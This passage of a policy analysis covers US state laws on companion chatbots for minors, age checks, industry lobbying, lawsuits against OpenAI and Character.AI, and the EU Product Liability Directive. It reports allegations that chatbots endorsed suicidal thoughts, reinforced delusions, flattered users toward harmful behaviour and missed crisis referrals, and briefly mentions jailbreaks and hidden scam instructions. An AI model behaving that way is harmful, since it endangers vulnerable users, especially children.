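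If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not one. The company may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a crisis protocol and publishes details of it. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

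From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. Companies must measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Companies could therefore use different methods, making their figures hard to compare.

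The bill's protections for minors were fairly weak because they applied only when a company knew a user's age. Governing reported that the bill had become much narrower since its first draft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which resembled Connecticut's law, but he promised to work on a new one the following year.

### Adam's Law

Newsom kept that promise by signing SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. Most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

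From then on, a company must assess the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. In it, the company must explain how it tested for each kind of harm, summarise the results and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. The company must then take reasonable measures against each risk it found and document those measures.

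A substantial modification is any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. A company that replaces its model several times a year may have to repeat the assessment each time. OpenAI's August 2026 update to ChatGPT, which scored worse on self-harm than the previous version, would probably have needed a new assessment if the law had applied.

The law also limits how children use a chatbot. By default, a child can talk to it for up to one hour without a break and up to two hours a day. The child receives no push notifications, and the chatbot does not remember earlier conversations. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to saved conversations under certain conditions. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging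 them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

Under California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. The law is more flexible than Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. This flexibility protects a teenager with a violent parent, but it also means a parent who expects an alert may not receive one.

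Companies must have an independent auditor check whether they follow the law. For chatbots available by 1 January 2029, the first audit is due by that date, then every two years. A company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows a greater risk to children. The company therefore has a reason to understate the risk, although the next auditor can examine its records. The public sees only a summary, and the state's attorney general can demand the full report only for cause.

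Lawmakers had considered closer supervision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June version that would have required yearly audits, full reports to the attorney general and access to anonymised data for researchers. Business groups called the duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and one warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The final law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. These companies must still assess their risks, but a small companion app popular with teenagers could operate for years before an outsider checked its assessment.

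SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward users known to be minors, without delaying the deletion until the replacements begin in July. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminders and the specific limits on sexual content for minors could lapse for six months unless another law covers them.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

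New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, only two months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the State Assembly passed it unanimously, despite significant opposition from technology and business groups.

California requires companies to find and reduce risks, while New York lists what a chatbot may not do. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets out 12 categories of unsafe feature. For users under 18, a chatbot may not:

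- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority over them
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- mislead minors about being a machine without feelings
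- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general bans by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety measures
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The attorney general's power to add features lets New York respond to new designs without passing another law. But the existing categories are broad. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

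There is evidence that flattery by chatbots can do harm. The California committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. But New York's law does not define flattery, so a company cannot be sure whether its chatbot may tell a pupil that an essay is excellent. Adam's Law is easier to apply because it targets only praise that is excessive for the context.

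New York's limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and says goodbye in an unusual way on Wednesday. The first message makes the second more worrying, but the law appears to stop the chatbot from using the earlier message. California's limit makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general could address the problem in regulations, and should do so before companies remove useful warning systems to comply.

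### The three laws compared

| | California's SB 243 | California's Adam's Law | New York's October law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 13 October 2025 | 10 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| Main start dates | January 2026, with yearly reports from 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027, with first audits by 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |
| Work mostly done once | AI notice and warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | Default time limits and parental controls | Choice of age-check methods |
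| Continuing work | Crisis protocol and yearly reports | Assessments before major updates, audits and tests of the controls with families | Keeping 12 categories of feature out of minors' chats |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer certain harms | Attorney general |
| Penalty or damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones, plus damages for harmed children | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and repayment of profits |

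These penalties can be large when many children are affected. A company that negligently left the time limits off for 10,000 children in California could owe up to $50 million. New York's law does not specify whether each message, child or feature counts as a separate violation, so the maximum is harder to predict. A New York court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data, which could cost more than the fine.

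### How definitions change coverage

Suppose the homework chatbot from the earlier examples has no personality and forgets each conversation when it ends, but answers questions on any subject. California's laws probably do not cover it, because it cannot keep up a relationship with a pupil. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so the chatbot would need to qualify for an exception in those states.

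New York's October law covers any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts tools for research or technical assistance that cannot respond on other topics. The homework chatbot would not be exempt, because a pupil could ask it about an argument with a friend. If the developer limited it to school subjects, it might be exempt, depending on whether homework help counts as research assistance.

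An update can also bring a product under a law that did not cover it before. If the developer gave the homework chatbot a friendly character and a long-term memory, pupils could form a relationship with it, and California's laws would probably apply. So the developer has to check the legal definitions when it adds a feature as well as when a new law takes effect.

A federal law could remove some of these differences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted three federal chatbot proposals early in the year, but Levy reported in October that Congress had done little to regulate AI.

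### How age checks work

To identify children under Adam's Law, a company asks the operating system or app store for the user's age bracket. If it cannot get one, it uses another method set out in state law. It can skip the age check if it applies the children's protections to all users. Few companies are likely to choose this, because adults would also face the two-hour daily limit unless the company knew they were not children.

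Under New York's law, a company can offer the restricted features only after an accepted age check shows that the user is an adult. A user's own declaration is enough to be treated as a minor, but not as an adult. The accepted methods come from the state's rules on addictive social media feeds. According to Net Influencer's *New York sets January 2027 deadline*, a company can check a photograph or video, or compare an email address or phone number with other data that indicate a person's age.

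Software that estimates age from a face is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. Its estimate can be several years off, so a company may set the cutoff above 18 so that fewer children pass as adults. The table gives a simplified example in which the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who fail |
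|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% |
| 21 | 9% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% |

An age-check cutoff of 25 keeps almost every 17-year-old out of the adult version, but nearly all 20-year-olds must accept the children's version or prove their age in another way. KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, warned New York's attorney general that some age-check methods have high error rates and recommended changes to balance accuracy with availability.

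New York's final rules require age checks to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them. At that minimum, a teenager who made ten independent attempts would still have about an 18% chance of succeeding, so companies should also limit retries. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) notes that the rules judge methods on accuracy, reliability and privacy instead of requiring one technology, so a company can switch to a better method without waiting for new rules.

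New York's social media law takes effect on 25 January, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), more than three weeks after the state's chatbot law. The chatbot law has its own basic requirements for any period when the social media rules are not in effect, so a company may need to adjust a new age check within the first month.

### The privacy objection

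Age checks can require adults to give a company a photograph or identity document before they discuss something private with a chatbot, such as depression or their sexuality. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that digital privacy and free speech groups oppose online age-check laws, many of which face legal challenges. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argues that a company cannot verify that a user is a minor without invading the user's privacy.

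New York's attorney general replied to critics of the social media rules that platforms such as Instagram were already checking ages, so doing so was technically and financially possible. That addresses concerns about cost but not about privacy, which the chatbot law addresses more directly. Companies must delete information collected for an age check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. They must also offer a method that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them.

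California's method can reveal even less to the chatbot company, which receives an age bracket instead of a document. However, the operating system or app store still needs information about the user's age, and a child using a parent's account on a shared tablet could appear to be an adult. These measures considerably reduce the loss of privacy, but users still have to trust companies to follow the rules.

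### Who shapes the bills

Companies have tried to influence these laws before they pass. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law but contained exceptions favourable to technology companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have helped Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

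Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exceptions or its part in shaping the bills. Bagchi said that he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused technology lobbyists of supplying complete bills and using other groups to make it look as if the bills had local support.

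The similarities between the bills suggest that someone coordinated them, but do not show who wrote them. The bills could also change before becoming law. Tobey and colleagues found that, of the twelve, only Hawaii's final law had no exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

Campaigners help write bills too. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* credits the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media with helping develop the October law. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* offers lawmakers a ready-made alternative endorsed by more than 70 organisations. In California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure, then dropped it after other child safety groups criticised its contents and the decision to bypass the legislature. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which built on that proposal.

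Companies and campaigners often understand chatbots better than legislators do, so their help with drafting can improve a bill. But a short exception in the wording they suggest can determine whether the law covers the most popular chatbots. Legislators could make this influence easier to judge by publishing the wording they receive and saying which parts they used.

### Evidence on harm

There is no evidence yet that these laws have reduced harm to children. Most have not taken effect, and companies will send their first reports under SB 243 in 2027. Those reports will give the number of referrals to crisis services but not what happened to the users. A rise in referrals could mean that more people were in distress, that the software had become better at recognising them, or that it was producing more false alarms.

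The closest available evidence is discouraging. New York has required crisis referrals since November 2025 (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, 2025), and California has required them since January 2026. Yet ChatGPT for Teens still missed many crisis referrals in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests later in 2026. The tests show that legally requiring a protocol does not make it reliable, though they do not show how ChatGPT would have performed without the laws.

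Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could compare New York with California in the first half of 2027, although companies may introduce the same changes in both states at once. Suicides are also too rare for such a short comparison to reveal a modest effect. Researchers could instead run the same simulated conversations before and after each law starts and count the missed referrals and banned behaviours. For New York, they would need to finish the first round before 1 January.

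## Lawsuits and product liability

California had no law on companion chatbots when Adam Raine died in April 2025, but his parents could still sue OpenAI there under much older rules. These rules make companies pay for harm from unsafe products, carelessness or misleading claims. If a court finds that a company should have fixed a known fault, the company pays damages, and other companies learn that ignoring a similar fault could be expensive.

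A judge can also order a safeguard directly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she believed her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. Her lawyer said the judge ruled in less than one business day.

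Companies also accept new duties when they settle lawsuits. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The settlement did not bind Meta's competitors, but Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

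Plaintiffs usually combine several legal theories, including defective design. Under strict liability, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses three tests for design defects: whether the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, whether its dangers outweigh its benefits, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

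Courts traditionally judge a product's design as it was when the product left the company's control. Because a hosted chatbot never leaves the developer's control, a plaintiff can argue that the court should judge the design in use on the day of the injury. What the developer learns after release also affects the third test, because a developer that has built a filter to catch a dangerous kind of answer can hardly argue that no safer design was available.

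A company must also warn people about dangers they would not expect, and in many US states this duty continues after the sale. US courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and its 1998 summary sets out the usual conditions for this continuing duty. The duty applies when the company knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, and can identify the people in danger and reach them with a warning they can act on. Those people must also probably be unaware of the risk, and it must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. Reaching users is easier for a chatbot company, which can show them all a notice within hours, than for a lawnmower manufacturer that may not know who owns its old machines.

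However, the Institute's post-sale rule requires only a warning. A company has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a company that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with care. A warning may do little for a teenager in distress, so plaintiffs who think the company should have repaired the chatbot usually need another legal theory as well.

Negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, is often the better fit. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

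B < P × L

A negligence test from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge that drifted loose in New York harbour, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. If the burden is smaller, failing to take the precaution is negligent. A credible report of a fault after release raises the probability the company should use, so a repair that once seemed unnecessary can become a legal duty even though the product has not changed.

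The last theory relies on consumer protection laws, which forbid claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer. A safety claim can be accurate at release and become misleading when the company learns of a fault. The company must then repair the fault or stop making the claim. In Florida, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A state can bring such a case without first proving that a chatbot is a product, a question courts are still debating.

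### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot service, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the service's design was dangerous for children and that the company had failed to warn parents. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue.

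The parties agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. While the case was still open, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was also facing other lawsuits and political criticism, so it is hard to say how much *Garcia* influenced that decision.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died. If they can prove this, the case will be partly about updates that made a product less safe. Besides damages, they want the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about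 methods of self-harm.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It replied in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, so that one court could handle them. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases concern GPT-4o and came from several California counties. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge paused all twelve until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for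 Adam Raine's death.

### The suits by Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). The complaint's ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, deceptive practices and public nuisance (conduct that harms the public's health or safety). The state is also suing CEO Sam Altman personally. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own scientists and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review.

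Florida is seeking damages, penalties and permanent court orders. One order would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. Another would stop it from collecting data from children under 13 without telling parents and getting their consent.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI spent the summer in federal court. OpenAI had moved it there, and it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, the judge sent it back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's claims, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports.

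On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). The request still appears to be pending.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states hired the same outside lawyers and that the complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a count about the testing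 of autonomous agents.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. They also want the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. That restriction would go well beyond compensating people for injuries, and a state judge would have to decide a technical question that legislatures have only begun to discuss.

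OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Even with that average, a few teenagers could spend hours a day on ChatGPT, and they are the most likely to appear in a lawsuit. The company also said it wanted policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

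### Whether a chatbot is a product and its answers are speech

The Garcia case produced the best-known ruling on both questions. Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbots' answers, but Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that the answers were speech.

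This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the settlement means no higher court will review it. Other judges do not have to follow it. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to reach a different result and dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information.

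In an earlier filing, OpenAI said it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

If higher courts decide that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, plaintiffs will find it much harder to win cases about what a chatbot said. They could still sue over a missing age check or an alert that never reached a parent. Developers therefore have good reason to keep these controls working, however the courts rule.

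### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) already includes software in its definition of a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It works through national laws, which the member states had to pass by 9 December.

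An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the company was careless. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company cannot avoid liability through its terms of use.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, a court considers when that control ended. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a hosted chatbot stays under its developer's control for as long as it runs. A chatbot released in 2027 may therefore have to be as safe as people are entitled to expect in 2029.

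A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if it controlled the software and the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This comes close to a duty to patch, although the directive allows claims only after someone has suffered damage. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so companies can improve their products without admitting a fault.

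Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This defence might cover an entirely new kind of jailbreak on the day it appears, but probably not after researchers have published it. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a scammer's hidden instructions exploited a defect in a chatbot, the developer could have to pay the victim in full and then try to recover money from the scammer.

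Courts will find open-weight models harder to deal with. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is unconnected to commercial activity, so a company that releases weights as part of its business may be liable. It is unclear whether a company still controls a released model when it can publish a repaired version but users may ignore it. A company that substantially modifies a downloaded model and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer itself.

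Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Courts may have to decide whether an older chatbot becomes a new product when its developer replaces the model. The new directive gives a substantially modified product a new ten-year period for claims, which suggests that a large enough change could make the chatbot a new product.

The company usually holds most of the evidence, such as test results and complaints. Once an injured person shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the court must also presume the point in question once the injured person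 shows that it is likely. The company can try to disprove these presumptions.

### A known flaw left open for three months

Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in the EU and the US in January 2027. An update on 1 March makes it confuse two strengths of a children's medicine, so it sometimes recommends five times the correct dose. A pharmacist reports the fault on 3 March, and staff confirm it the next day. They could block answers about children's doses within a week for $50,000. Managers postpone the work because the same staff are preparing a new feature. On 1 June, a father follows one of the wrong answers, and his daughter spends a week in hospital.

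Staff had estimated in March that the chatbot would give 20 wrong doses a month, or 60 in three months. If one in 20 of those led to a serious overdose, there would be three overdoses. At an average loss of $100,000 each, the expected harm would be $300,000. The filter would have cost a sixth of that, so a US court would probably find the delay negligent.

The table compares this injury with one on 2 March, the day before the pharmacist's report.

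| Claim | Injury on 2 March | Injury on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Strong, because an update caused the defect | Strong, with better evidence and the missing repair as a second ground |
| Defective design (US) | Possible if the court treats the chatbot as a product | Stronger, because staff had identified a safer alternative |
| Failure to warn (US) | Weak unless the company should have known of the fault | Strong, because a notice could have reached every user |
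| Negligence (US) | Depends on whether the company should have tested the update | Strong |
| Deceptive claims (US) | Weak if the company believed its safety claims | Strong if it kept advertising answers as "checked by pharmacists" |

The three-month delay matters less in the EU because the company is liable there even if it was careful. In the US, the delay turns an uncertain case into a strong one and could lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct.

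In an EU court, the family could probably get the judge to order disclosure of the pharmacist's report and the staff's estimate by presenting a copy of the conversation and the hospital's records. Once the family had proved the defect, the court would presume that it caused the injury, because an overdose is the typical result of a wrong dose.

The company might argue that the father should have read the leaflet. The directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child is not responsible for her father, so his mistake probably would not reduce her compensation.

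If the fault came from another company's model, the family could sue both companies and recover the full amount from either one. The companies would then have to work out how much each should pay. The health company should therefore keep a record of when it told its supplier about the fault.

### Whether liability adapts faster than legislation

Liability law can respond quickly because terms such as "reasonable" and "defective" don't have to be amended when technology changes. The eight states cited the Hugging Face break-in in court within three months, while California's frontier AI law still does not clearly require a report of such an event. A lawsuit can also influence a company before any ruling, and the Raine suit may have influenced ChatGPT's parental controls in this way.

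Actual rulings take much longer. Garcia took 15 months to settle, and Florida's case was back in its original court after three months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the Californian judge grouped the suits about it. A jury may eventually decide what OpenAI should have done with the model, long after its removal. Such a verdict would still be useful if it dealt with a general failure, such as ignoring warnings from staff, but it would offer little guidance on the filters on a newer model.

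The results are also likely to be uneven. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims and could reach nine different answers. OpenAI argues, fairly, that suits against one company do not directly protect people who use its rivals' chatbots. Lawsuits work best for serious injuries with an identifiable victim. A job applicant who loses an interview because of a biased system has not suffered any type of damage that the EU directive covers.

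Liability can also discourage companies from investigating safety problems and recording them. Florida's complaint relies on warnings by OpenAI's staff, and a manager who reads it might tell colleagues to raise their concerns by phone. In the health chatbot example, the most damaging document is the estimate that staff made because they took the fault seriously, and a company that never investigated would not have one.

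The law already limits how much a company can benefit from not knowing about its product's dangers. A US court can find a company negligent for a danger it should have known about, and can punish it for destroying evidence. In the EU, an injured person does not need to prove what the company knew, and courts presume against the company if it withholds relevant evidence. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, so a company can fix the fault without strengthening the case against it.

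These rules are less effective for near misses, which a company can ignore without anyone outside noticing. US aviation law offers a partial solution. It keeps official accident investigators' reports out of damages suits, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. Legislators could similarly protect an AI company's near-miss reports if the company promptly sends them to a regulator and repairs the fault. For example, a company would be protected if it reported the dosage fault on 4 March and blocked the answers a week later, but not if it waited until June.
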